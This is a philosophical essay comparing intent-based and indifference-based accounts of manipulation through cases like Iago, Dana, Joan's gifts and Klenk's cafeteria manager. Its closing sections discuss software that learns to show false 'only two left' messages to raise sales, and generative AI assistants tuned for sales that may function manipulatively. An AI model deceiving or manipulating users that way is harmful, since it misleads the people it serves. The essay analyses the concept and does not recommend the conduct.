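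The parallel with lying may count against Dana. Noggle defines lying as asserting something the speaker *does not believe* to get someone else to believe it. Dana wants Eve to believe that their friends lend each other their cars all the time, but she has no view on whether this is true, so she doesn't believe it herself. By this definition she is lying, and for Noggle all lies are manipulative. In the same passage, however, he says that liars try to get others to believe what they themselves take to be *false*, which does not fit Dana. A strict-intent theorist who relies on the parallel has to choose between the two wordings, and under the first, Dana is manipulative, as Baron also holds.

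### Honest mistakes and identical methods

Noggle points out that harmless and manipulative influence often use identical methods. One person may describe starving children vividly so that a friend will feel as sad as the facts warrant, while another does so to stir up feelings that he thinks the facts don't justify. A psychologist may use conditioning to give a patient desires the patient thinks she ought to have, while someone else may use it to give a person desires that conflict with her own judgment. No list of manipulative methods could separate these cases, so Noggle concludes that they differ in the direction the influencer means to move the other person.

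Cohen gives examples of influence that steers someone well but still looks manipulative. In one, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice, which is to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same, but he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. He therefore keeps a straight face and speaks without enthusiasm so that she won't guess his plans. Cohen thinks Michael is manipulating Rachel even though he is trying to help her act on a good reason.

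Gorin has a more sinister case, which Cohen also discusses. Jacques believes that he would have no reason to go on living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation, although nothing has gone wrong with Jacques's reasoning.

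If these verdicts are right, Noggle is wrong about what a manipulator has to intend, but manipulation could still depend on the influencer's intentions. Michael and James both act on a plan that they hide from the other person. A friend who gave Rachel the same advice in the same flat voice because he was tired would not be manipulating her, nor would a lecturer who put the same arguments to Jacques in a seminar be manipulating him.

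The comparison of methods does not clear Dana either. According to Noggle, influence is not manipulative if it is sincere, meaning that it accords with what the influencer takes to be true, relevant and appropriate. His examples are a racist who shares the fears he spreads, a child who sulks because he really thinks his troubles matter more than other people's, and an advertiser who believes in the product. Unlike them, Dana does not believe what she is conveying, but she also isn't trying to lead Eve astray. A contrast between sincere counsel and deliberate misdirection therefore does not cover her case.

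### Rules, blame and using people

Noggle also argues from the purpose of a rule against manipulation. It makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they can't tell when they are doing it. Iago knew he was leading Othello astray, but Luca couldn't have known that he was doing so. If manipulation requires intent, Noggle says, at least one person will always be in a position to know whether it has occurred.

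But the shrugging Irving, who suspects that he is exaggerating, can also tell what he is doing. He could easily follow a rule against playing on his sister's guilt without checking. The argument therefore excludes honest mistakes, and perhaps unnoticed risks, but not recklessness in the criminal law's sense. It also assumes that people know their own intentions, which Baron denies.

Calling someone a manipulator is usually an accusation, and Noggle thinks it is an accusation of "a certain kind of insincere, conniving intention". Of Iago and Luca, only Iago deserves it. But, as with the different versions of Irving, both may be manipulating even though Iago is more to blame.

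Moore's point that intentions are hard for others to know applies especially to Noggle's account, as Noggle admits. If Smith makes Jones very angry, we can't tell whether Smith manipulated him without knowing how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle would rather teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than set up a system of blame or punishment. We are most likely to know what our friends and relatives believe and intend, but he thinks there are usually better ways to respond to them than blame.

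Renzo's account explains more clearly why Iago's intention matters. Iago relies on Othello to weigh the evidence, draw a conclusion and act on it, without forcing him to do anything. In Renzo's view this is a special way of using a person as a means, because the manipulator turns the victim's capacity to act for reasons against the victim. Luca doesn't use Othello in this way. Renzo thinks even a manipulator who wants to help someone get what she wants uses her like this, since he still imposes that end on her instead of leaving her free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

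This explanation requires the manipulator to have some plan for the other person, but it is less clear that the plan must include that person making a mistake. Mills describes a manipulator as someone "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", for whom a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better. This describes Dana accurately. Yet Mills's definition requires a manipulator to know that her reasons are bad, and Dana does not know whether hers are. If the trouble with manipulation is that it treats reasons as levers, Mills's definition is narrower than her explanation, and Baron's account fits the explanation better.

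### How to answer Baron's case

A strict-intent theorist could reply that Dana did intend to mislead Eve, whatever she tells herself. She may not have wanted Eve to be wrong about their friends, but she wanted Eve to think that Dana knew what she was talking about. Dana knew this was false, because she was making things up. This reply is quite convincing, and it should apply to most people who assert things without caring whether they are true.

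It does not work as well for pressure, which Baron also counts as manipulation. Suppose a father wants his grown-up son to sell his motorbike. He brings it up at every meal, a little louder each time, until the son gives in. The father has considered that his son may just be worn out, but he doesn't care whether he has convinced him or exhausted him. He isn't pretending to know anything, and he has no plan to wear his son down, since he would be just as happy to win the argument. A critic could insist that he must have such a plan, deep down. But if the only evidence for this hidden intention is that the behaviour looks manipulative, the intention no longer helps us decide which behaviour is manipulative.

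A second reply treats a means that someone foresees and accepts as one that he intends. Strict-intent theorists already accept part of this. A man who falsely tells his wife that he was at the office wants her to believe him and knows that the belief is false, but he would prefer it to be true. Mills requires only that manipulators know their reasons to be bad, and Noggle only that they try to move someone away from what they take to be the ideal. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, purpose as to the influence and knowledge of its defect can satisfy both accounts. The strict-intent view is therefore a little less strict than it sounds. It resembles the judgment that a man who pumps poisoned water for wages poisons the household intentionally, although he doesn't want to harm anyone.

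The father, however, only suspects that he is wearing his son down. To include him, a defender would have to say that a person intends whatever he sees as possible and is willing to accept. German criminal law takes roughly this view, and can treat someone who recognises that a result is possible and reconciles himself to it as having acted intentionally. But if we adopt the same usage for manipulation, the shrugging Irving intends his sister's unwarranted guilt, and the strict-intent view differs from the aim-plus-recklessness view mainly in its vocabulary, as long as "reckless" has its legal meaning. The defender can then reach the right verdict on the father only by conceding most of what Baron wanted.

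It is more consistent to say that the father behaves badly but does not manipulate his son. Noggle supports this reading by arguing that manipulation is one vice among several. Someone who gives sincere advice can still be pushy or cruel, or fail to respect the other person's right to reject it. A sincere racist may even do something worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be racist, because he holds the views. On this approach the father is a bully and Dana is careless with the truth, and we can criticise both without widening the meaning of "manipulation".

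This reply is coherent, but it is hard to accept from Eve's side, for the reasons that favoured Baron's view. It is far more convincing about Luca, who did not treat Othello's judgment as an obstacle to anything he wanted.

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily say, but they disagree about what that is. Noggle mentions that Gillian Brock thinks a sincere advertiser who relies on non-rational persuasion can be manipulative, and he disagrees with her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether the influencer has to recognise the fault. Philosophers with a theory to defend are not ideal sources on ordinary usage. Better evidence would come from asking people with no such theory to judge Iago, Luca and Dana separately, with the words and the outcome held fixed. Their answers about Dana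 would matter most, since the rival theories mostly agree about Iago.

Even a clear result might not end the argument. Noggle says that readers who don't share his intuitions can treat his definition as a proposal for how to use the word. They can then judge it partly by whether it draws attention to something morally important. His definition draws attention to scheming, and Baron's to disregard for how one gets one's way. Someone deciding whether to trust Iago again would want to know about his scheming. Baron's concept is more useful to Eve, because Dana will probably ask to borrow something else.

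### Manipulating through a machine

Iago could have kept out of sight by letting Luca find out about the handkerchief, knowing that Luca would go straight to Othello. Iago would then have manipulated Othello through Luca, who would have been both honest and a victim himself.

On the strict-intent view, a machine that has no intentions can only be in something like Luca's position. It can't manipulate anyone, just as it can't lie, but people can use it to manipulate. Suppose the owner of an online shop sets up a program to tell customers that only two lamps are left, when the warehouse is full. She manipulates her customers through the program. A second owner instructs a similar program to sell as many lamps as it can. It tries different messages, and "only two left" sells the most. If she never learns of this, nobody has manipulated her customers, although they read the same false message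 and buy the same lamps.

If the second owner later reads the message, realises it is false and leaves it up because it sells lamps, she becomes a manipulator by Mills's standard. But if she only suspects something is wrong and avoids looking, she may never become one. An anti-manipulation rule based on the strict-intent view would therefore give her a reason not to check, unless it treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Baron's view gives her no such reason, because she is reckless as soon as she consciously disregards the risk.

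In a large company, it may also be unclear whose intention counts. Noggle raises this problem for political advertisements, which dozens of people may work on. He asks whether all of them must think the advertisement's reasons are bad, or only a majority, or the person who made the final decision, or the one who delivers the message. In a bigger lamp shop, the copywriter might believe that stock is low, the warehouse manager might know that it isn't but never see the website, and the director might approve the message without asking either of them. The company would be misleading its customers every day, yet a strict-intent theorist might find no one in it who had manipulated them.

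## Joan's gifts: manipulators who do not know their own motives

In *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014), the philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. The gifts make them feel guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manne tells the story so that it seems plausible both that the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this. If someone asked why she had sent her nephew an expensive watch, for example, she might sincerely say that she is fond of him.

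Joan probably knows that she would like more attention, but she doesn't know that the gifts have anything to do with this wish, or that they work by causing guilt. She is unaware of both her aim and the kind of means she is using, like Ruth when she thinks she is only chatting to her daughter about her lonely evenings.

Manne goes further and suggests, in a line the encyclopedia quotes, that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to". Neal, the narrator of David Foster Wallace's short story "Good Old Neon", is such a person. He has spent his life managing the impression he makes on others, and he considers himself a fraud. He goes into analysis, confesses this, and finds that he is using the confession to make the analyst think he is clever. He takes up meditation and sits painfully still so the teacher will admire him.

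Unlike Joan, Neal sees his motive clearly, at least in retrospect, and acts on it anyway. A man who has resolved to give up smoking but lights a cigarette at a party still lights it intentionally. A strict-intent theorist can therefore call Neal a manipulator without much difficulty, since he intends the analyst to think more of him than he believes he deserves, even though he wishes he didn't. His case shows that a person can manipulate while trying not to. Joan's case is harder for the strict-intent view because she is not aware of anything to resist.

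### What follows if Joan manipulates

If Joan manipulates her relatives, people can manipulate without being aware of their aim. Baron also holds this view. But Joan has noticed no risk, so Baron's formula includes her only if "reckless" can mean indifferent.

The case is consistent with the view that a manipulator needs an aim. Suppose the nephew has another aunt, Peg, who loves buying presents and sends him the same watch. He hasn't rung her since the spring either, and he feels just as guilty. Few people would call Peg manipulative. If Joan is a manipulator and Peg isn't, the difference must lie in why they give, because the watch and the guilt are the same. Manne therefore still needs Joan to have a motive, but not to know what it is. An influence-centred theorist can't appeal to this difference in motive, and would have to explain Joan another way, perhaps by her gifts' tendency to cause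 guilt.

*On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper mainly about well-meant manipulation, takes a similar position. It treats manipulative behaviour as always intentional, but holds that intentional behaviour need not be "entirely deliberate or self-transparent". On its account, manipulators must also be trying to get people to think, feel or behave in fairly specific ways. Joan meets this condition if she means her gifts to produce guilt or a visit, but an uncle who sends his family baffling presents just to unsettle them probably doesn't.

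In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether someone can pursue an aim without being conscious of it at the time, and so manipulate "accidentally". He complains that accounts like Noggle's leave this open. But "accidentally" is misleading in Joan's case. If Peg's watch happened to arrive on the day her nephew realised he had forgotten her birthday, his guilt would be an accident. If Manne is right about Joan's motive, though, it is no coincidence that she sends her gifts to the people who neglect her.

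### Could Joan be innocent?

As the encyclopedia points out, anyone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan's behaviour is manipulative. Noggle could deny it too, but for a reason that has little to do with awareness. He judges an influence by the influencer's own standards. Joan thinks that her relatives neglect her. If she also thinks they ought to feel guilty about it, then the guilt is an improvement by her standards, and Noggle would have to say she is not manipulative even if she had planned to make them feel guilty. To test awareness alone, we have to add that the gifts cause more guilt than Joan herself would think fair. For example, her nephew might lie awake over one forgotten birthday card, which Joan would consider absurd.

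Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle's standard is too lenient. He imagines a man, Egon, who is convinced that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal whenever they serve Egon's interests. Egon lies, flatters and bullies to get what he wants, but the account doesn't count this as manipulation because he believes he is leading people towards their ideal state. The account therefore implies that the more self-centred a person's view of other people is, the less able he is to manipulate them, which is the opposite of what one would expect. It would also wrongly count Egon as manipulative if, in a weak moment, he were honest with someone at his own expense, because by his own standards he would be leading her astray.

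Joan is much milder than Egon, but Werner regards Egon as an extreme case of a bias that affects nearly everyone. People who want something from others tend to persuade themselves that the others would benefit too.

Joan's case also challenges one of Noggle's reasons for focusing on the influencer's own standards, that the influencer can then always tell whether she is manipulating. Werner reports Manne's objection that this leaves everyone else, including the target, unable to tell. If Joan can't tell either, nobody can. Werner also thinks it would not be enough for her to look into her own heart, as Noggle recommends. Suppose she asks herself what would be good for her nephew and decides he would be happier if he were closer to his family. She may believe this sincerely, but the belief could be about her own loneliness. Werner compares such beliefs to a supposed biography of David Hume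 that contains nothing about Hume's life and much that matches Aretha Franklin's, where we would not take the author's word for whose life it described.

One could also reply that Joan's relatives feel manipulated but have not been. People who have neglected an aunt may prefer to think that she is manipulating them than that they owe her a visit. Peg's nephew could make the same complaint about Peg, and he would be mistaken, so feeling manipulated is poor evidence of manipulation. But whether Joan *behaves* manipulatively doesn't depend on how her relatives feel. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* treats behaving manipulatively as an attempt, which can fail. If Joan's nephew sends the watch back unopened and never thinks about it again, she may have behaved manipulatively without manipulating him.

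*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* goes further in separating manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. It argues that the first may cause the second but that the second needs its own account, and it defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains. On this definition, a guilty visit to Joan is manipulated only if an injustice explains it. One could believe that Joan was angling for the visit and still doubt that she had done her nephew an injustice.

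A strict-intent theorist may prefer a third reply, that Joan does intend her relatives to feel guilty but has hidden this from herself. People do deceive themselves in this way, as when a man who drinks too much leaves out his first glass and honestly reports three when he had four. The theorist can then still claim that manipulation requires intent, but must concede Manne's point about awareness, because a person is not aware of an intention she has hidden from herself. The remaining disagreement with Manne is mostly about whether a motive that guides someone's behaviour without her knowledge counts as an intention.

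### What would count as evidence

Joan's denial is weak evidence either way. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* observes that people accused of being manipulative tend to swear that they aren't, and that this is often self-deception. But innocent people also deny it. If we treated every denial as a further symptom, nothing Joan said could clear her, and the accusation would be worthless. As with Ruth, the evidence has to come from what Joan does.

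Who gets the gifts may indicate Joan's motive. Suppose her niece visits every week and gets a birthday card, while her nephew, who never calls, gets a watch. Fondness alone doesn't explain the difference. The pattern isn't conclusive, because Joan might send more to people she rarely sees when she has no other way to show affection. The evidence would be stronger if the nephew started calling every Sunday for reasons unrelated to the gifts and Joan soon sent him only cards.

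We could also see what happens when the gift doesn't make the nephew feel guilty. If he is delighted with the watch, writes a cheerful thank-you letter and carries on as before, Peg would be pleased. If Joan is hurt and starts to mention her bad hip and the long winter, that change of method makes sense only if she wanted something other than his pleasure. A single disappointed remark would show little, because most people like to be thanked in person. The evidence would be stronger if the same thing happened with several relatives over several years.

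Someone could tell the giver how her presents affect the recipient. Peg would be dismayed to learn that hers made her nephew miserable, and would probably send something smaller. Joan might be dismayed too, even if she has an unconscious motive, but in that case we would expect her to find another way to make people feel guilty. If she is deceiving herself, she may also try not to find out. She might never ask the one sister who would answer honestly, change the subject when gifts come up, and have an explanation ready before anyone accuses her.

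Planning also suggests intention. If Joan chooses presents that her nephew can't afford to match, and arranges for them to arrive just before a family party, she is fitting means to an end. If she sends the same crystal bowl to everyone who has annoyed her, it looks more like a habit that grew out of a grudge. Between these extremes, it may be impossible to tell whether she has an intention that she hides from herself or an unconscious motive that never became an intention. Either is much easier to distinguish from Peg's generosity than from the other.

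### Children and people with personality disorders

A two-year-old screams on the supermarket floor until his father buys him sweets. Unlike Joan, he knows what he is trying to get, but he may not know that the screaming works because it embarrasses his father. If he is manipulating his father, then manipulation doesn't require understanding how one's influence works. The encyclopedia suggests that children may be too young to have the complicated intentions some theories require, and that they often resort to manipulation because they have no equally effective way to get what they want.

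The sincerely sulking child, who Noggle says is not manipulating anyone, is a different case, because he may know exactly what he is doing. Noggle thinks this kind of selfishness calls for trying to awaken the child's sympathy for others. That is sensible advice, but parents who believe their son is manipulating them can follow it too.

Adults can also be manipulative by habit. People with borderline or antisocial personality disorder are often described as manipulative. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing quoted in the encyclopedia, writes that for some patients with personality disorders, manipulativeness is "an integral part of their interpersonal style". The more ingrained a habit is, the less likely a person is to consciously plan each act. If manipulation required such a plan, the people clinicians most readily call manipulative would often not be manipulating anyone.

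However, the clinical label does not prove that the behaviour is manipulative. A nurse who feels pushed around by a patient's threat to discharge himself knows the effect of the threat, but she has to infer the motive. The patient may be trying to get her attention, or he may be frightened and want to go home. Bowers also says one can see manipulation as a normal response to imprisonment, a low-key way for prisoners to fight back against a system that has taken away their freedom. On this view, imprisonment might explain the behaviour better than the prisoner's personality does.

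Someone who does manipulate others may still deserve less blame. According to Werner, Jason Hanna argues that manipulation need not involve culpability, and Manne is sympathetic to the idea. This allows us to say that the two-year-old manipulates his father without treating the child as a schemer. We can also blame Joan less than someone who sets out to cause guilt, but more if her sister has tried to tell her and she has refused to listen. A patient who has asked for help in changing how he treats people, and sometimes fails, resembles Neal, whose efforts to stop count in his favour even when they don't succeed.

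The word "manipulative" would still be useful if nobody were to blame. The father can learn from it that buying the sweets will teach his son to scream, and Joan's nephew can learn that the guilt he feels on opening the parcel may be a poor guide to how much he owes her.

Some machines that influence people can't report any motive, and others can give accounts of their motives that may be inaccurate. If Joan is a manipulator, neither fact alone shows that a machine isn't one, because she can't accurately report her motive either. But we already know that Joan has wishes and grudges, and we are asking which of them explains the watch. With a machine, we may not know whether it has a motive at all.

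## The insincere politician and the cafeteria manager: carelessness without recklessness

Joan may not know why she sends her nephew expensive presents, but two of Michael Klenk's cases concern people who know exactly what they are doing and don't want to lead anyone astray. One is a politician who finds that voters care a great deal about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and they elect her, although she doesn't care about it at all. The other is a school cafeteria manager who knows that pupils take more of whatever he puts in certain places. The manager wants them to eat well, so he puts the healthy food there.

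Klenk believes the politician and the cafeteria manager are both manipulators and that the strict-intent view can't explain why. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to move people away from the right beliefs, desires or emotions. But voters who accept a good argument for a true conclusion are thinking as they should, and the politician has no objection to that. The manager may expect pupils to pick the salad without thinking about why, but their thoughtlessness is at most a side effect that he accepts.

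Neither the insincere politician nor the cafeteria manager is obviously reckless in the legal sense, because it is hard to identify an unjustifiable risk created by making a sound argument or placing salad prominently.

### Choosing a method because it works

In Klenk's view, philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to do. Manipulators choose a method of influence because it will get them what they want, not because it will show the other person reasons. A persuader wants people to change their minds because they see a reason to. A coercer has to give his victim a reason to comply, or the threat won't work. A manipulator may offer good reasons, bad reasons or none, depending on what works.

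In Klenk's terms, a method "reveals reasons" if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognise the reason. The method need not be an argument. For example, a photograph of a flooded high street might help voters feel as worried about flooding as they should. Whether the politician manipulates voters with the photograph depends on why she chose it.

The account covers open pressure as well as trickery. *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (Klenk, 2021) borrows a case from Gorin in which a man and a recovering alcoholic are competing for the same promotion. He drinks in front of her and offers her drinks. He is open about his aim, but he didn't choose this method to show her reasons.

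The manager is a more doubtful case. Some food has to go at eye level, and some defenders of "nudges", which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented, conclude that deliberately choosing that food isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a job applicant on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes. The example shows that people can misuse an unavoidable kind of influence, but not that the manager does, and the encyclopedia reports no consensus on which nudges are manipulative.

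The politician does seem manipulative, but there may be a simpler reason than the one Klenk gives. Voters who hear her talk about rivers will assume that she cares about rivers, and she lets them think so. Klenk objects to explaining the case by a rule against acting on insincere influence, because this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to fall for manipulation. But we can describe a false belief about what a candidate cares about without mentioning manipulation.

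To separate the two explanations, suppose that she is candid. She tells every meeting that she has no feelings about rivers, that her audience evidently does, and that she can show them why a new treatment plant is worth the money. She would have told scare stories instead if they had polled better. On Klenk's account she is still a manipulator, though I doubt many of her listeners would agree. She resembles the roofer who throws a slate without looking and hits nobody. Her listeners could fairly object only to what she would have done to them in other circumstances.

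### Two conditionals and a definition

Klenk has stated the account in two ways. The draft *Interpersonal Manipulation* uses two conditionals, which manipulators violate:

- If the method had not shown the other person reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method, if the influencer chose it, would show the other person reasons.

The first is about the influencer's priorities and the second is about the method. The draft's formal definition counts people as manipulators if they violate either one, but elsewhere the draft describes manipulation as violating both.

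The manager violates both. Putting the salad at eye level doesn't show pupils why they should eat it, and he chose to put it there anyway. He would have satisfied both with a sign about vitamins, if he had put it up to help pupils understand what they were eating and it had succeeded.

The politician satisfies the second conditional, because her arguments do show voters reasons. Klenk suggests that she violates the first, but this is less clear. These voters respond to good arguments. If her arguments had shown them no reasons, she would presumably have lost votes and tried something else, so she also satisfies the first conditional if we read it literally. To reach Klenk's verdict, we have to imagine that the same speeches would have won just as many votes without showing anyone a reason, and that she would still have given them. This fits his remark that manipulators may care about reasons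 as a means but never as a final end.

A doctor wants a patient to understand why he needs blood pressure tablets, so she draws a diagram and patiently explains it. He understands none of it, but he takes the tablets because she has been so kind. The doctor satisfies the first conditional, since she would have tried something else if she had known the diagram would fail. But she violates the second, because her method did not show him any reasons.

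| | Violates the first? | Violates the second? | Manipulates, if one violation is enough? | Manipulates, if it takes both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician (success held fixed) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cafeteria manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Klenk wants to count the politician as a manipulator, and surely nobody wants to count the doctor as one, but neither way of joining the conditionals gives both results. Joining them with "or" makes a well-meaning person a manipulator whenever her explanation fails, while joining them with "and" means the politician is not a manipulator.

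The second conditional doesn't even solve the problem Klenk introduces it to solve. He imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock, and adds the second conditional to allow for this. But a proof does show reasons to Spock, so anyone who sends him one satisfies that conditional.

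The definition in *(Online) Manipulation* avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on whether the method actually reveals reasons. People act manipulatively if they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and *disregard* whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have to do so. The doctor is not a manipulator under this definition, because she cares whether her patient understands. The manager is a manipulator, and so is the politician if "disregard" covers people who care about reasons only because reasons win votes.

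In this paper, Klenk still uses a conditional as a test. He suggests asking whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications if these had not shown users reasons to be mindful. He writes that the notifications are manipulative if the answer is "no", but this looks like a slip. On his account, the designers are careless if they would have sent the notifications anyway, so the answer that indicates manipulation is "yes".

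### How Klenk differs from Baron

Baron and Klenk both require the manipulator to have an aim, though it need not be conscious. Baron describes the aim as getting people to *do* what one wants, while Klenk explicitly includes getting them to think or feel something.

Baron and Klenk differ over whether the manipulator must have noticed a risk. If Baron uses "reckless" as lawyers do, her manipulator realises that she may be misleading someone or pressing him unfairly. Klenk's manipulator need not have noticed anything, so his account includes the unthinking Irving and the mother who talks about her lonely evenings whenever her daughter mentions a job abroad. The draft calls this "negligence", but not in the lawyers' sense, since the politician has overlooked nothing. If the doctor drew her diagrams to help her patients understand but never checked whether they followed them, she would be negligent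 in the everyday sense, but she would not be manipulating them.

If Baron uses "reckless" to mean practically indifferent, as Antony Duff does, her view is much closer to Klenk's. Klenk lists her 2014 chapter among earlier defences of ideas like his. Criminal lawyers have a similar debate. In *Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) asks whether the usual ranking of mental states gives too much weight to what people know and too little to what they want, and whether "culpable indifference" could remedy this.

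Baron and Klenk also differ over what the manipulator disregards. Baron's manipulator has too little concern for the other person as an agent. Klenk's disregards something narrower, whether this particular method shows the person reasons. Klenk's account therefore handles the pest who keeps offering good but unwelcome arguments well. He chooses them to show the other person reasons, so he isn't manipulating her. The account does worse with the financial adviser who despises her clients and explains things clearly only because that gets them out of her office fastest. She has the same motive as the politician and also uses a good method, so if Klenk is right about the politician, she manipulates her clients by telling them the truth as clearly as she can.

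### Reasons, truth and bullshit

Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar wants people to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and may say something true if it suits him. Klenk's manipulator is indifferent to reasons in the same way.

Dana fits both descriptions. When she tells Eve that their friends lend each other their cars all the time, she has no idea whether this is true and doesn't care whether it gives Eve a reason to lend hers. The politician fits only one, because she need not be bullshitting about the environment. She may have checked every figure in her speeches and believe all of it, but she would have been just as happy with bad arguments if they won as many votes.

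*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* describes Iago's influence on Othello as "reckless and negligent", even though Iago keeps careful track of the truth in order to hide it. He cares whether Othello sees any reasons only insofar as they make Othello act as he wants. Klenk (2024) similarly says in *Rethinking Manipulation* that few fraudsters deceive people for the sake of deceiving, and that most would be content to get the money some other way. On this view, lying is just one of the methods that an indifferent person may find effective.

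The calculating Irving therefore counts as a manipulator along with the unthinking one. But Klenk's account does little to explain why plotting against someone seems worse than not caring how one influences them. "Careless" is also too weak a word for Iago. Klenk later replaced it with "indifferent" because "careless" made readers think of lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

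According to Klenk, the philosopher Don Fallis suggests that people can deceive or bullshit only in a setting where others expect the truth. Klenk doubts that manipulation has a similar limit. Parents, lovers and friends teasing one another can manipulate even where nobody expects to hear reasons. He thinks the setting affects whether manipulation is wrong, but not whether it counts as manipulation.

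### Sellers, parents and people in suits

Klenk accepts that his definition makes many commercial dealings manipulative, since few sellers choose their words to help customers see whether they have reason to buy. He also accepts that it includes much of what parents do with young children. A father who pretends that the spoon is an aeroplane, for example, isn't trying to show his toddler the reasons for eating peas. Klenk even allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation with force added.

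Klenk replies that manipulation is not bad in itself, but is wrong where the norms of a setting require people to persuade one another instead. Lovers may manipulate each other and have nothing to regret. Parents owe their children more explanation as they grow up, so the aeroplane game that charms a two-year-old would insult a fifteen-year-old. Klenk cites studies by Magda Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis, who found that how serious people judge manipulation to be varies with the context.

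This answers the complaint that the account condemns too many people, but not the complaint that it misapplies the word "manipulation". Klenk agrees with Noggle that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation. Yet a man who buys a suit because interviewers prefer men in suits has chosen it for its effect, and he may not care whether it is evidence of how well he would do the job. The account would then count him as a manipulator, and calling his manipulation harmless doesn't help if he isn't manipulating anyone.

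The reply also makes whether manipulation is wrong depend mostly on the norms of each setting, which Klenk does not spell out. If we discovered that a car salesman who flatters his customers manipulates them, we would still know very little about whether he does anything wrong. We would also need to know whether a car showroom requires persuasion, and how much.

Klenk does not always treat manipulation as neutral, either. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he says that manipulative behaviour is an injustice, though perhaps a trivial one, and he applies this to flirting and paternalistic advice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that manipulative lovers have nothing to regret. If manipulating someone always wrongs them a little, it matters a good deal whether the man in the suit is a manipulator.

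Klenk could improve the account by narrowing it. He says that a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the ends of everyone who reads it. Suppose she has ten accurate posters and picks the one that sells the most medicine, but would never use a poster that misled people or gave them no reasons. She treats showing people reasons as a condition that any method has to meet. She satisfies the first conditional, and she doesn't disregard reasons. But Klenk's later formulations require the aim of revealing reasons to *explain* her choice. Under those, she might count as a manipulator, because she chose this poster over the other nine for its sales.

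The conditional gives the better result here because it distinguishes the honest marketer from a competitor who would use any poster, and it still includes a perfume advertisement that shows only a man on a horse. It doesn't help the father with the spoon, but the appeal to context is most convincing in his case.

### A function in place of an intention

A definition of manipulation that requires an aim and a disregard for reasons suits people better than software. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) therefore loosens both requirements. The influence must still have a goal, so accidental effects don't count, but the goal may be a function instead of an intention. The manipulator also no longer needs an attitude to reasons, as long as the means of influence does not have the function of revealing reasons.

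Klenk gives the example of a website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription. The design has the function of keeping subscribers, even if nobody intended this. One employee might have added a compulsory phone call for security and another a long survey out of curiosity, and the company might have kept both because fewer people cancelled, not because they helped anyone decide whether to stay. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), another of Klenk's posts, takes the same approach to software that "wants" people to spend more time on a site, where "wants" is a metaphor for what the software in fact optimises for.

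This change also settles a question that Baron's account left open, whether a manipulator can lack a concern that it is incapable of having. Klenk says it can. In his 2021 paper, he argued that most artificially intelligent machines could not understand causes, let alone reasons, and that this was an obstacle to their influencing people without manipulating them. On this view, the incapacity is a reason to call the machines manipulative rather than an excuse for them.

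But replacing the attitude with a function makes the account broader still. A musical mobile above a cot has the function of sending a baby to sleep, and it does this without showing the baby reasons, yet few people would say that it manipulates the baby. Calling a person "indifferent" contrasts them with someone who cares, or at least could. The functional account no longer distinguishes an indifferent influencer from a thing to which neither caring nor indifference applies.

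Klenk's account has a clear advantage when people use software to influence others, because they gain nothing by staying ignorant of what the software does. On the strict-intent view, the lamp-shop owner who never read her program's false messages does not manipulate her customers. On Klenk's view, she manipulates them as soon as she lets sales alone decide what they read, and he says the same about automated website testing.

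### What this allows us to say about generative AI

Klenk describes several ways generative AI can be involved in manipulation. A fraudster may use it to write a message that seems to come from a child in distress, and a campaign may use it to make pictures of foreign-looking people that will stir up hatred. In both cases, the indifferent party is a person who uses the system as a tool. But if a company tunes a customer-service assistant to increase sales, Klenk thinks the assistant itself may function manipulatively, whatever anyone at the company intended.

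In January 2024 he treated this as a future possibility, because he thought applications such as ChatGPT did not yet adjust their output to any goal except predicting text. Yet the same paper describes a 2022 method of training language models on people's rankings of their answers, which already gives the models a goal beyond predicting text.

Klenk also says that we can understand generative AI systems as bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, because they produce text without regard to truth. This needs some qualification, since he also reports that training on rankings made answers more truthful. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the systems manipulate. His definition requires influence with a goal, and a program that continues a sentence without any tendency to steer the reader has no such goal. He obscures this by calling manipulation a "super-category" of bullshit, which suggests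 that all bullshit is manipulative. He rightly worries that every generative AI system might then count as a manipulator, with no way to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses. If we keep the requirement of a goal, the sales assistant may be a manipulator, but a program that tidies up a user's own letter is not.

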